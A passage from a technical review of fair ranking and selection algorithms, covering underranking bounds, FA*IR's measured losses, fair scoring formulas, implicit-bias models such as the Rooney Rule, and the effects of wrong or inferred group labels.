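which is 2 with e = 0 and 1.67 with e = 0.1. Gorantla and colleagues prove a general version for any number of groups, with caps and floors on blocks of places. For equal shares it gives 1/(1/g + e), so with four groups and no slack somebody may fall to four times their original place.

A fixed count tolerance distributes this burden differently. In the table, everyone ranked above the person is in the same group as that person.

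| Place in score order | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest place with s = 1 | 8 | 18 | 98 | 198 |
| Factor | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Earliest place with e = 0.1 | 9 | 17 | 84 | 167 |
| Factor | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 1.67 |

One place of slack helps people near the top but barely helps the person ranked hundredth. On a long list, any fixed count tolerance lets the factor approach 2.

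A bound on underranking also limits how many of the best items drop out of the top K. With a factor of γ, at least K/γ (rounded down) of the K best items stay in the top K. A factor of 1.67 keeps at least six of the best ten in the top ten.

Gorantla and colleagues designed a re-ranking method that reaches the lower bound whenever each block's floors and caps are whole numbers and leave some slack. With blocks of ten places and e = 0.1, it puts the six best items in the first block, the next six in the second, and so on, which leaves four gaps in each block. No item falls by more than a factor of 10/6 at this stage. The method then fills the gaps with items from further down the list, first from any group below its floor of four and then from any group below its cap of six. These items only move up, so the factor does not grow.

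The researchers tested the method on two public datasets. German Credit has 1,000 adults, ranked by the creditworthiness score of the German agency Schufa. COMPAS has nearly 7,000 US defendants, ranked from the lowest predicted risk of reoffending to the highest. The protected groups were people under 25 (15 per cent of the pool) and people under 35 (55 per cent) in German Credit, and women (19 per cent) and African Americans (55 per cent) in COMPAS. For each group, the researchers set a minimum share of the places, varied it from below the group's share of the pool to above it, and measured underranking and nDCG in the first 20, 40 and 100 places.

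Underranking rose with the required share wherever the score order under-represented the protected group. For African Americans in COMPAS, the exact method of Celis and colleagues reached almost the same nDCG and representation as the new method but had much worse underranking. Part of this difference arises because the test rounded the floors up at every prefix. A required share of 55 per cent then reserves the first two places for the protected group, so if the highest-scoring defendant is not African American, they drop to third place or lower, a factor of at least 3. The new method had to satisfy its floors only over longer stretches of the list. Under an equal-representation rule with d = 1, the highest scorer always keeps first place, so this comparison overstates the harm such a rule would do to individuals at the top.

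### Measured losses with FA\*IR

The FA\*IR paper, whose method sets a minimum count with a binomial test, defines utility in terms of individuals. Ordering loss is the largest difference in score between a listed person and someone less qualified who is placed above them. Selection loss is the largest difference in score between a person left off the list and someone less qualified who is on it. Both use scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each loss falls on a particular person.

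Zehlike and colleagues re-ranked people in four datasets, setting the minimum proportion p to a round number near the protected group's share of the pool. The datasets were COMPAS, German Credit, the 2014 results of 1.6 million people who took the SAT (the US college admission test), and 40 profiles for each of three searches on XING. On the SAT, women scored about 25 points lower than men on average, out of 2,400. Re-ranking changed nothing in the XING searches. The table gives the cases where the protected group gained places. "Places lost" is the number of places lost by the person with the largest ordering loss.

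| Data and protected group | k | p | Share of pool | Share of top k, by score | Share of top k, re-ranked | nDCG | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African American | 1,000 | 0.5 | 51% | 25% | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| COMPAS, men | 1,000 | 0.8 | 81% | 73% | 77% | 1.000 | 161 |
| German Credit, under 35 | 100 | 0.6 | 55% | 24% | 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| German Credit, under 25 | 100 | 0.2 | 15% | 9% | 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
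| SAT, women | 1,500 | 0.6 | 53% | 49% | 57% | 1.000 | 365 |

Roughly doubling African Americans' share of the list lowered DCG by 1.4 per cent, and doing the same for people under 35 lowered it by 0.9 per cent. These results are the most relevant to equal representation because the re-ranked lists are close to half and half. In another test, raising the share of under-25s in German Credit to 30 per cent, twice their share of the pool, left nDCG almost unchanged.

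Individuals could lose far more than the ranking as a whole. In the SAT data, nDCG fell by 0.0004, yet one person dropped 365 places on a list of 1,500. The ordering loss was only 1.7 per cent of the score scale, so hundreds of people with slightly lower scores had moved ahead. In COMPAS with African Americans as the protected group, the selection loss was 0.11, meaning someone left off the list scored 0.11 higher than the lowest-scoring person on it. A court or an employer would find this harder to explain to that person than a 1.4 per cent fall in DCG.

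On a list of 1,000, the first ten places have less than 4 per cent of the total weight, so most of the DCG comes from places further down. Neighbouring weights there are almost equal, so changes in order hardly affect the DCG. Zehlike and colleagues attribute the small changes in utility to the top positions, which they say dominate the measure and change little, but that explanation does not fit their longer lists.

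The FA\*IR paper compares its algorithm with a method by Feldman and colleagues that changes scores instead of counts. That method gives each protected person the score of the person at the same relative position in the other group, so that the groups' score distributions match, and then sorts everyone by score. FA\*IR had an equal or smaller ordering loss in every test. It had a larger selection loss only in the SAT test (0.0083 against 0.0042), where it also moved the worst-affected person further, by 365 places against 241.

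### Changing the formula instead of the list

A designer can also keep the ordinary sort and change the scoring formula until its top k meets the constraint. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2025) gives the example of an admissions officer who weights school grades and SAT scores equally and admits the top 500. Only 150 of them are women, and the officer needs 200. The officer thinks the two measures matter about equally and so accepts any weights between 0.45 and 0.55. Weighting grades at 0.55 and the SAT at 0.45 meets the target. If no weights in that range had worked, the officer would have had to give up either roughly equal weighting or the target.

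Part of the motive for using a single formula is the legal risk of re-ranking, which can hold members of different groups to different standards. Cai cites the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. A single formula treats everyone's grades and tests alike, but it is doubtful that this makes it legally safer. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion test because of who had passed, and the court ruled against the city. Rewriting a formula after seeing whom it selects looks rather similar.

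Here is a small case with one place for a woman among two. All marks run from 0 to 1.

| Applicant | Grades | Test | Score, weights 0.50 and 0.50 | Score, weights 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.790 |
| Second man | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| Woman | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.738 |

As the weight on grades rises, the woman's score rises and both men's scores fall. She overtakes the second man when the weight passes 0.545. Under the original weights, the selected pair now scores 1.525 instead of 1.55, a loss of 1.6 per cent.

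With two attributes, each applicant's score plotted against the weight is a straight line, and the top k can change only where two lines cross. An algorithm can therefore go through the allowed weights in order, updating the count of protected applicants whenever someone enters or leaves the top k. Cai's version keeps the current top k in one queue and everyone else in another, so it can skip crossings within either group. On 384,977 candidates for India's IIT-JEE engineering entrance exam, it ran more than 40 times faster than the previous method.

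With three or more attributes, the weights can move in many more directions. For small k, Cai's algorithm starts with the top k under the original formula. It swaps one applicant in that set for one outside it, checks whether any allowed weights could produce the new set, and repeats the search from each set it finds. For large k, it uses a general optimiser, with the weights as continuous variables and a yes-or-no variable for each applicant. With three attributes, both approaches ran thousands of times faster than the earlier method on the IIT-JEE data.

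### How hard the search is

Cai also tried to show that no algorithm could be fast on every pool. With three or more attributes, a fast algorithm would also give a fast way to check whether any three of n points in a plane lie on one line. That problem is at least as hard as 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that 3SUM takes about n² steps, so Cai concluded that finding a fair formula probably does too.

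The assumption behind this argument was disproved in October 2026, when Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solved 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps. Their algorithm does not speed up the search for three points on a line, because the known reduction goes from 3SUM to that problem, not the reverse, and they list the problem as open. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, re-established many similar results under a different assumption, about detecting evenly spaced numbers, but the three-point problem is not among them. For now, nobody has a fast algorithm for fair formulas or a good reason to think that none exists.

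Two of Cai's other results do not depend on 3SUM. The problem is NP-hard if the number of attributes is unlimited, and with d attributes (d here is not the gap tolerance), algorithms restricted to certain kinds of comparison need at least about n^(d−1) steps. Such lower bounds are weaker evidence than they look, because they can sometimes be beaten by methods outside the restricted model. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did this for 3SUM, which had a bound of n² in a model of this type. Loosening the tolerance does not help in the worst case, since Cai proved that an algorithm that handles a wider band would also solve the strict version.

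Ties make the problem harder still when there are several protected groups. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) gives an example with five candidates and two places, where changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 leaves two candidates tied for second place. Whether the formula meets the constraint can then depend on which of the two is selected. With many tied candidates and many groups, even checking whether a given formula has some compliant top k is NP-hard, including when there are only two attributes.

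For a fixed k of 2 or more, the same paper derives a bound of nearly n^k steps when the number of groups grows slowly with the pool. That bound depends on conjectures from the same field as the 3SUM assumption, and others in that field have also been refuted. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) concerns one of these and cites a refutation of another, the exponential time hypothesis. Cai still obtains an efficient method when there are only a few groups and k is small. This method also chooses among the compliant formulas, minimising either the change in the weights or the loss of utility under the original formula. Cai argues that minimising the utility loss can give a formula less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

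### What a fair formula costs

Cai tested many starting formulas on 7,214 people in COMPAS, selecting the top 50 with bands centred on one half. A band of 44 to 56 per cent allows 22 to 28 places, a count tolerance of s = 3. The last column gives the average loss of total score, measured by the original formula, for the outward search and for the general optimiser.

| Allowed change in each weight | Allowed share of the top 50 | Starting formulas outside the band | Repaired | Average utility loss |
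|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34–66% | 39 | 19 | 0.48% and 1.21% |
| 0.05 | 40–60% | 44 | 8 | 0.45% and 1.33% |
| 0.05 | 44–56% | 47 | 6 | 0.72% and 1.32% |
| 0.025 | 40–60% | 44 | 3 | 0.12% and 0.14% |
| 0.075 | 40–60% | 44 | 18 | 2.42% and 3.19% |

Narrowing the band from 16 percentage points either side of one half to 6 points hardly changed the average loss, but the share of formulas that Cai's algorithms could repair fell from about a half to an eighth. The averages cover only the repaired formulas, so they leave out the cases where the constraint was hardest to meet. Allowing larger changes in the weights repaired more formulas but raised the average loss. The repaired lists also used the whole tolerance. The protected group's average share was almost exactly 60 per cent with the 40–60 per cent band and about 55 per cent with the narrowest band.

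If the rule applies only at place k and the original formula defines utility, re-ranking gives at least as much utility as a new formula. Any compliant top k that a new formula produces is also available to re-ranking, which picks the compliant set with the highest utility. Re-ranking also finds a compliant list whenever the pool has enough members of each group, whereas the search for a new formula often finds none.

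A formula has a different advantage, which is that the designer needs group labels only to set the weights and can then score new applicants without knowing their group. But nothing guarantees that next year's top 500 will have the same balance, and Cai's constraint doesn't restrict the order within the top k. An admissions office that only needs 500 names may accept these limits and can check the balance again each year. A recruiter's screen would still need a rule for the prefixes.

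## When the scores are biased against a group

If the scores understate the quality of one group, ranking by score leaves out some of its members or places them below people of lower quality. A constraint on group counts can then raise the true quality of the list.

Suppose the recruiter's model in the running example multiplies every group B applicant's true score by 0.8, while group A's scores are correct. Group B's best applicant has an observed score of 90 but a true score of 112.5, and group B's other applicants have true scores of 103.75, 97.5, 87.5, 75 and 62.5. The table gives the DCG of each list by the observed scores and by the true scores, which the recruiter cannot see.

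| Rule | List | Observed DCG | True DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or d = 3 | A A A B A B | 308.3 | 325.4 |
| d = 2 | A A B A B A | 308.0 | 327.3 |
| d = 1 | A B A B A B | 303.4 | 333.5 |
| Order of true scores | B B A B A A | 295.5 | 339.5 |

The lists with the lowest observed DCG have the highest true DCG. With d = 1, a B applicant who scored 78 on the screen replaces an A applicant who scored 88. The observed total falls by 10 points, but the true total rises by 9.5. The exchange would break even if the bias factor were 78/88, or 0.886, and would lower the true total under any milder bias.

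The tolerance d also affects how much of the loss from bias the rule recovers. The ranking by true scores has gaps of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so a rule with d = 2 permits it. The slack lets either group be ahead, but a system that maximises observed utility uses it to put more of group A, which the scores favour, near the top. With d = 2, the system recovers only 1.9 of the 14.1 points lost to the bias, compared with 8.1 with d = 1.

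### One reserved place

This model of bias comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018), which studies the Rooney Rule. The US National Football League adopted that rule in 2002, and it requires a team looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. In the model, a committee judges one group correctly and multiplies every true score in the other group by the same factor β, which is below one. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose a constant factor because it roughly fits studies in which evaluators marked down women and minority candidates with equal achievements. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025) applies the model to two institutions that select from the same candidates.

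Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that both groups' true scores follow a power law, in which the chance of scoring at least x is 1/x^t for some t above 1. With t = 2, one applicant in four scores at least 2 and one in a hundred scores at least 10. Lifetime citations and sales of creative work roughly follow such distributions, with a few people far ahead of the rest.

Their simplest case has two finalists and a bias so strong that the committee ranks the whole under-rated group last. Without the rule, it picks the best two people from the favoured group. With the rule, it picks the best person from each group. In a large pool, the second-best person in the favoured group is worth 1 − 1/t times as much as the best, on average. If the under-rated group is q times the size of the other, its best member is worth q^(1/t) times as much. The rule therefore raises expected utility if

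q > (1 − 1/t)^t.

With t = 2, the second-best person is worth half as much as the best, and the rule helps if the under-rated group is more than a quarter of the size of the other group. With t = 1.1, it helps if the under-rated group is more than about 7 per cent of the other's size. This threshold never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, so the rule always helps against this extreme bias when the ratio of group sizes is above that.

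The rule is less useful when the bias is milder, because the committee may have had good reason to prefer the person the rule removes. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an exact condition for large pools. For two groups of equal size, two finalists and t = 2, the rule raises expected utility only if β is below about 0.54, so the bias must almost halve the scores. They also calculate that, in this case, the person it adds is truly better than the person it removes 61 per cent of the time with β = 0.5 and 18 per cent with β = 0.9.

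They proved that if reserving one place helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more. They also found that the rule is safer when scores have a ceiling. With two equal groups and two finalists, reserving a place raises expected utility in every sufficiently large pool, for any bias that caps the under-rated group's scores at some level under the ceiling. But the gain can be tiny. If 50 people in each group have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best person in the under-rated group averages 0.98 and the second-best in the other group averages 0.96.

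### Floors for a whole ranking

A floor of one reserved place is weak for a long list. In their 2020 work on biased rankings, Celis and colleagues proved that, for any set of true scores, some choice of floors at every prefix makes the system return the best list, however strong the bias is.

The proof uses the fact that multiplying a group's scores by a constant factor doesn't change the order within the group. A biased ranker therefore still orders B's applicants correctly and makes mistakes only in comparing B with A. Setting each group's floors to its counts in the true best list corrects these mistakes. In the running example, B's floors are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. A system that maximises observed utility under these floors has to put B's two best applicants first, and its full ranking is B B A B A A.

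These floors depend on the true scores, which nobody knows, so Celis and colleagues looked for a floor that a designer could set in advance. When both groups' true scores come from the same distribution, the natural floor is the group's share of the pool, which is its expected share of every prefix in the best list.

They proved that when true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a floor at the pool share, applied at every prefix, gives nearly the best possible expected utility for any β. With DCG weights, the proportion of utility lost shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/√k as the list length k grows. The proof requires each group to have at least k members. The floor does not depend on β, so an employer can set it without estimating how biased its interviewers are.

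### Why the argument favours proportional shares

The recovery theorem supports a half share for each group only if the groups are the same size. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an employer selects 100 of them. With β = 0.75, nobody in B can have an observed score above 0.75, and more than 100 members of A almost always do, so the employer selects nobody from B beyond the number of places a floor reserves for it. The table gives the expected total of the true scores of those selected, which is about 95.0 for the best possible selection.

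| Places reserved for B | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is half of the pool | 89.9 | 91.7 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| B is a quarter of the pool | 93.3 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 93.2 |

When B is a quarter of the pool, reserving half of the places for B is no better than excluding B. The loss depends on how far B's count is from its pool share, and 0 and 50 are equally far from 25. If the bias were milder, the employer would select some members of B without a floor, so reserving half of the places would be worse than having no floor.

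Slack has the opposite effect here from the one in the running example. If the rule requires 50 places for B with a tolerance of 10, the biased employer selects only 40 members of B, and the total rises from 93.2 to 94.3. With equal groups, the same tolerance lowers the total from 94.9 to 94.7. A designer who wants equal representation from unequal groups therefore needs a different justification, and should expect some loss of quality even if the scores are biased.

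### Scores from India's engineering entrance exam

Celis and colleagues tested their floors on the 2009 results of the IIT-JEE, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which 98,028 women and 286,942 men took. The two score distributions were similar, but men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2, and men's scores were more spread out.

In the first simulation, an employer ranks 100 of 1,000 candidates. The exam score counts as the true score, and the employer multiplies women's scores by 1/4, 1/2 or 1, where 1 means no bias. Women make up a half, a third or a quarter of the pool. Celis and colleagues varied the minimum share of women in every prefix from zero to half and averaged the results for each combination over 5,000 trials.

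With bias, the floors raised true DCG as long as they required no more than women's share of the pool, and the best floor came close to the unattainable optimum. Without bias, the floors lowered it only slightly unless they were very high. Results were similar for citation counts from millions of scientific papers, whose distribution has a much longer tail. For the citation analysis, the researchers left out position weights and inferred authors' sex from their first names.

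In a second simulation, Celis and colleagues treat the exam scores as biased. Many girls in India leave school early to work at home or to marry, so they expect a woman to do better at university than a man with the same score. They raised women's scores until women's average matched men's, and treated the results as the true scores. They then used the original scores to fill 10,000 places, about as many as the institutes offered, with a minimum share for women of between 10 and 25 per cent.

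Floors from 11 to 19.4 per cent raised the average true quality of the students admitted. The best floor, 15 per cent, was well below women's share of the pool, which was about 25 per cent. This is probably because men's scores were still more spread out after the adjustment, which leaves more men among the top 3 per cent of candidates. Setting the floor at the pool share, as in the theorem, would have lowered quality here, and a floor of 50 per cent would have been much further from the best value.

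The simulation compared a floor with a scheme that the institutes introduced in 2018. The scheme adds places, called supernumerary seats, until women hold at least 14 per cent of each programme, and takes no places away from men. A programme with 100 places that usually admits 8 women would add 7 places and reserve 15 of the 107 for women. The scheme lowered average quality at every share above 10 per cent, and did worse than a floor with the same number of places.

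An extra student raises average quality only if she is better than the average student already admitted, while a floor raises it whenever the woman who gets the place is better than the man who loses it. Celis and colleagues note that the scheme was not meant to maximise average quality. The institutes also avoided taking places from anyone, a benefit the average does not measure.

### People in two under-rated groups

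Someone who belongs to two under-rated groups may face both biases. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, multiply the two factors, so a person in groups with factors of 0.9 and 0.8 has a combined factor of 0.72. They compare setting a floor for each group, such as one for women and one for ethnic minorities, with setting a floor for every combination of groups. They measure the utility ratio, which is the expected share of the best possible true utility that the selection achieves.

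Suppose 400 applicants, 100 from each combination of sex and majority or minority status, compete for 200 places. True scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both factors are close to zero. The table shows how many are selected from each combination.

| Floors | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | Utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.83 |
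| 100 women, 100 minority applicants | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 67 women, 67 minority applicants | 100 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0.89 |
| 50 from each combination | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

Separate floors at each group's pool share do worse than no floors. A biased selector who wants as many majority men as possible can meet both floors with the same people, by taking every minority woman and nobody from the other two combinations. Lower floors avoid this, but Mehrotra and colleagues proved that no pair of separate floors can bring the ratio above 8/9 in this case, for large pools and factors near zero. Setting a floor for every combination close to its pool share brings the ratio as close to 1 as the designer likes if the pool is large enough, and the designer needs to know only the size of each combination.

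The ratio of 8/9 results from extreme bias. The general theorem shows that separate floors fall short whenever both factors are below 1 and no combination is too small, but the loss it guarantees can be tiny. With both factors at one half and the same pool and number of places, the guaranteed loss is about 0.01 per cent, although the actual loss may be larger. The loss also shrinks if the employer selects only a small part of the pool, because the best few people in every combination then score close to 1.

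Separate floors for each group, set at its share of the pool, are enough when the biases add up, as when an evaluator takes 10 points off for each group a person belongs to. They are not enough when the bias against a person in both groups differs from the sum of the two separate biases. A designer rarely knows which case applies, so floors for each combination of groups are safer. With several attributes, however, there are soon more combinations than places on a short list.

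### Several biased judges

A panel may have several rankings and no scores. Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023) found in *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* that a floor still recovers the best selection when every judge's ranking may be biased, if there are enough rankings. The number needed depends on how the panel combines them.

Under the Borda rule, each judge gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower. The number of rankings needed then grows only as a power of the number of candidates, but it grows exponentially if the panel counts only first choices. Every Borda ranking contains information about every candidate, whereas first choices give little information about the others when one strong candidate almost always comes first. A panel of five interviewers is therefore far from the conditions of the theorem, but it still has a reason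 to use complete rankings.

The guarantee assumes that the judges' true and biased rankings come from the same random process, though this process can include some judges with no bias or the opposite bias. Without such assumptions, no method can guarantee even a small fraction of the best quality, with or without a floor.

### If the assumptions fail

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume equal distributions because differences between groups appear small compared with the effects of bias in many settings, and because this is the first case to explain. The right floor depends heavily on this assumption. In the example with 500 applicants from each group and 100 places, suppose that B's true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1. The best selection then has about 26 people from B instead of 50, and a total true score of 91.2. Giving B half the places yields 90.2, hardly better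 than the 89.9 from excluding B.

It is hard to tell from past decisions whether a gap comes from bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive a formula for estimating the bias from a record of hires. If an employer makes one hire a year from two equal groups, and 4 of 20 hires come from the under-rated group, the estimate is β = 0.5 with t = 2 and β = 0.4 with t = 1.5. The formula assumes that the groups have equal distributions, so it attributes the whole shortfall to bias and cannot be used to test that assumption.

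The assumption of a constant factor matters much less. The recovery results require only that observed scores rank the people within each group in their true order, so Mehrotra and colleagues could extend theirs to any bias that always gives the better of two people in the same combination of groups a higher observed score. An evaluator meets this condition by deducting 10 points from everyone in a combination, or by marking down strong candidates more than weak ones without changing their order.

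Bias that reorders people inside a group is more serious. If a recruiter underrates only those members of B who have foreign degrees, B still gets its places under a floor, but they may go to the wrong people. Boehmer and colleagues studied a version in which bias swaps randomly chosen pairs of candidates from different groups, and so affects members of the same group unequally. A floor still helps, but the quality they can guarantee falls further below that of the best selection as the swaps grow in number and size.

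All of these models also treat people's true scores as independent draws. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic and that their model leaves out how applicants respond to the floors.

### Critics and defenders

Kleinberg and Raghavan describe critics of the Rooney Rule who argue that a shortlist drawn entirely from the majority may contain the strongest candidates, especially when few others apply. Forcing employers to interview weaker candidates could then reinforce the stereotypes the rule is meant to reduce. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model supports the critics when bias is mild and the under-rated group is small. Others object to the effect on people outside the protected groups. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a lawsuit, since dropped, in which the US Department of Justice accused Yale University of bias against Asian American and white applicants.

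Defenders reply that the alternatives are weak. Celis and colleagues cite evidence that training does little to reduce implicit bias. An employer could divide the under-rated group's scores by β, but only if it knew β. An openly prejudiced interviewer could also give scores too low for any correction to repair. A floor works even when β is unknown or the scores are that low. Celis and colleagues add that a floor achieves nothing if a biased manager interviews the required candidates and then refuses to hire any of them.

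Defenders also hope that meeting strong candidates will change the selector's judgement. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) models a panel that sees the true quality of the people it selects. With the rule, the panel's bias falls at a rate that depends on the length of the shortlist, whereas without it the rate is roughly one over the number of applicants, because a biased panel with many applicants rarely selects anyone who could prove it wrong. However, the model assumes that a panel never sees evidence that increases its bias, so it can only predict improvement.

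They also ran an experiment in which 76 online workers chose 10 of 100 coloured tiles in each of 25 rounds. Half of the tiles were blue, and their displayed values were about two-thirds of their true values. After each round, the workers saw the true values of the tiles they had chosen. Over the last 15 rounds, workers who had to choose at least one blue tile averaged 4.0 blue tiles per round, compared with 2.5 for the others. Unbiased choices would have averaged 5.

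The workers under the rule chose more blue tiles than it required, which suggests that they had learned from the true values. But their selections were worth slightly less, at 87 per cent of the total that someone who knew the bias could have achieved, compared with 89 per cent for the other workers. The floor increased representation but slightly reduced quality, even though the scores were biased. Employers also learn far less than these workers did, because they rarely get an exact measure of how good each person they chose turned out to be.

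## When group labels are wrong or unknown

An equal-representation rule counts the members of each group, so a wrong label makes the counts wrong. If the software records a member of A as a member of B, A's recorded count is one too low and B's is one too high in every prefix that includes this person. With two groups, the recorded difference between the counts is then off by two.

Suppose the software in the running example records the A applicant with 95 points as a member of B. With d = 1, the greedy method lists the applicants with 100, 95, 92, 90, 88 and 83 points. Their recorded labels are A B A B A B, with a gap of at most 1. Their true groups are A A A B A B, with a gap of 3 at place three. This is the original score order, so one wrong label has removed the whole effect of the constraint.

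The opposite error can harm an applicant without changing the group counts. If the software records B's best applicant, with 90 points, as a member of A, the list becomes 100, 83, 95, 78, 92 and 70. By true group, A and B each hold three places, and the gap never exceeds 1. But the applicant with 90 points, who was fourth in score order, has lost their place to someone with 70.

Group labels are often missing. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the problem, lists privacy rules and people's unwillingness to disclose among the causes. Many organisations therefore infer them from other data. US lenders and health insurers, for example, estimate race from surnames and addresses.

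### Re-ranking on inferred labels

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how a re-ranker performs with inferred group labels. They used LinkedIn's DetConstSort, with targets that matched each group's share of the population. In simulations with three or four groups, they varied label accuracy from 10 to 100 per cent and produced lists of 300. The lists moved further from the target as accuracy fell, and some were less fair than ranking by score alone. Utility barely changed, so monitoring only nDCG would not have revealed the problem.

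They then re-ranked 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 US startup founders by the money they had raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes by rating. The people in all three datasets had stated their own gender, and three online workers judged each person's race from a photograph. The researchers compared a re-ranking that used these labels with re-rankings that used software's guesses of race and gender from names or faces.

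In the chess data, every re-ranking that used guessed group labels was much less fair than the re-ranking that used the reference labels, and one was less fair than the original ranking.

| Ranking | Labelling error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 15 White and 2 Asian men labelled as Hispanic men, 3 Hispanic men labelled as White | Hispanic men had a smaller share than in the original ranking |
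| Founders | All five people labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian | Hispanic men remained under-represented |
| Founders | Three high-scoring Black men labelled as Asian or White | Two low-scoring Black men moved to very high places |
| Equestrians | White women labelled as Asian men | White women rose sharply and became over-represented |

In the chess ranking, places meant for Hispanic men went to White men whom the software had mislabelled as Hispanic. This problem especially affects small groups, because a few mislabelled members of a large group can take all their places. The equestrian re-rankings were close to the target on average, but Asian men were under-represented in most of them because the software had labelled many Asian men as White.

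Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not give inferred labels to a fair ranking algorithm unless the labels are extremely accurate. Their reference labels for race were only the impressions of online workers, but this does not weaken the finding that errors can push a group below its original position. Re-ranking may still be a safer way to use doubtful labels than training a ranking model to be fair. *Hidden or Inferred* (2024) tested both artificial errors and commercial services that guess gender from names, and found that re-ranking withstood wrong labels better than fair training did.

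### Using probabilities instead of guesses

Mehrotra and Vishnoi replace each label with a known probability P(a, l) that person a belongs to group l, and they assume that each person's group is independent of everyone else's. A classifier can supply these probabilities if its confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 belong to the group.

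The error probabilities are known exactly when a system adds the errors itself to protect privacy. Suppose a pool has 80 members of A and 20 of B, and the system reverses each label with probability 0.2. On average, 16 members of B keep the label B and 16 members of A are given it. A recorded label of B is therefore right only half the time, although 80 per cent of all labels are right.

Replacing group probabilities with each person's most likely group can make an unbalanced list look balanced. Suppose 50 people certainly belong to B, and 50 others each have a 51 per cent chance of belonging to A and a 49 per cent chance of belonging to B. The software labels all of the second 50 as A, so a list of all 100 people that alternates between the two labels looks balanced, but its expected number of B members is 50 + 0.49 × 50 = 74.5.

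Drawing each label at random according to its probability fails in a different way, because the re-ranker selects people after the draw. If the 10,000 best candidates each have a 1 per cent chance of belonging to A, the draw labels about 100 of them as A. A balanced list of 100 then includes 50 people labelled A, but everyone on the list still has a 99 per cent chance of belonging to B, so the expected number of A members is one.

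Mehrotra and Vishnoi therefore constrain the expected counts. The expected number of A members in a prefix is the sum of the listed people's probabilities of belonging to A, and the best list must keep this sum below a slightly loosened cap. The actual count can differ from the expected one, so they guarantee only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no group exceeds its loosened cap in any prefix, where δ is the chance of failure the designer accepts.

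### Why one ratio tolerance cannot work

Suppose each person in the pool independently has a probability of 1/2 of belonging to group A and 1/2 of belonging to group B. Whichever two people take the first two places, the probability that both belong to A is 1/4, and the probability that both belong to B is also 1/4. So one group holds both places, twice its equal share, with probability 1/2.

A ratio tolerance r allows each group at most 1 + r of the first two places. If r is below 1, one group cannot take both, so every list breaks the rule at least half the time. Choosing the order at random does not help, because this is true of every order. A tolerance of r = 1 would avoid the problem but let one group fill the entire list. No single ratio tolerance can therefore both restrict the list and be met reliably at every prefix.

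The proportion of A members is more predictable in longer prefixes. With the same probabilities, the number of A members among the first i people varies like the number of heads in FA\*IR's coin tosses, so its standard deviation is 1/√i of the equal share, or 32 per cent at length 10 and 10 per cent at length 100. The ratio tolerance can therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√i, so the number of extra places grows in proportion to √i.

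The next table gives the tolerances for a list whose expected counts are equal. "Certainty" is the probability that a person belongs to their more likely group. The last two columns show the smallest count tolerance that holds at that length with at least 90 per cent probability. These tolerances start at half a place, the smallest that works at every prefix when the labels are known.

| Certainty | Standard deviation at 10 | Standard deviation at 100 | Tolerance at 10 | Tolerance at 100 |
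|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3 | 8 |

With no information about anyone's group, the required tolerance is six times the known-label minimum at length 10 and sixteen times at length 100. A tolerance of three places lets a group hold anywhere from 2 to 8 of the first ten places, which hardly constrains what a recruiter sees on screen. At length 10, labels that are 99 per cent certain add almost nothing to the required tolerance. A rule that must hold at every length simultaneously needs a somewhat larger tolerance than these figures.

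The calculation assumes that labeling errors are independent, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a classifier mislabels every surname from one region, the errors all go in the same direction and their total grows in proportion to the list's length, which would make the table far too optimistic.

### The general bounds

For g equal groups and a list of k places, Mehrotra and Vishnoi set the ratio tolerance at length i to a multiple of

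γ(i) = 12 × ln(2kg/δ) / √(i/g).

A parameter c > 1 controls the trade-off between fairness and utility. The best list under the programme stays within cγ with probability at least 1 − δ, and its utility is at least that of any list that stays within (c − √c)γ with the same probability. With c = 4, for example, these bounds are 4γ and 2γ.

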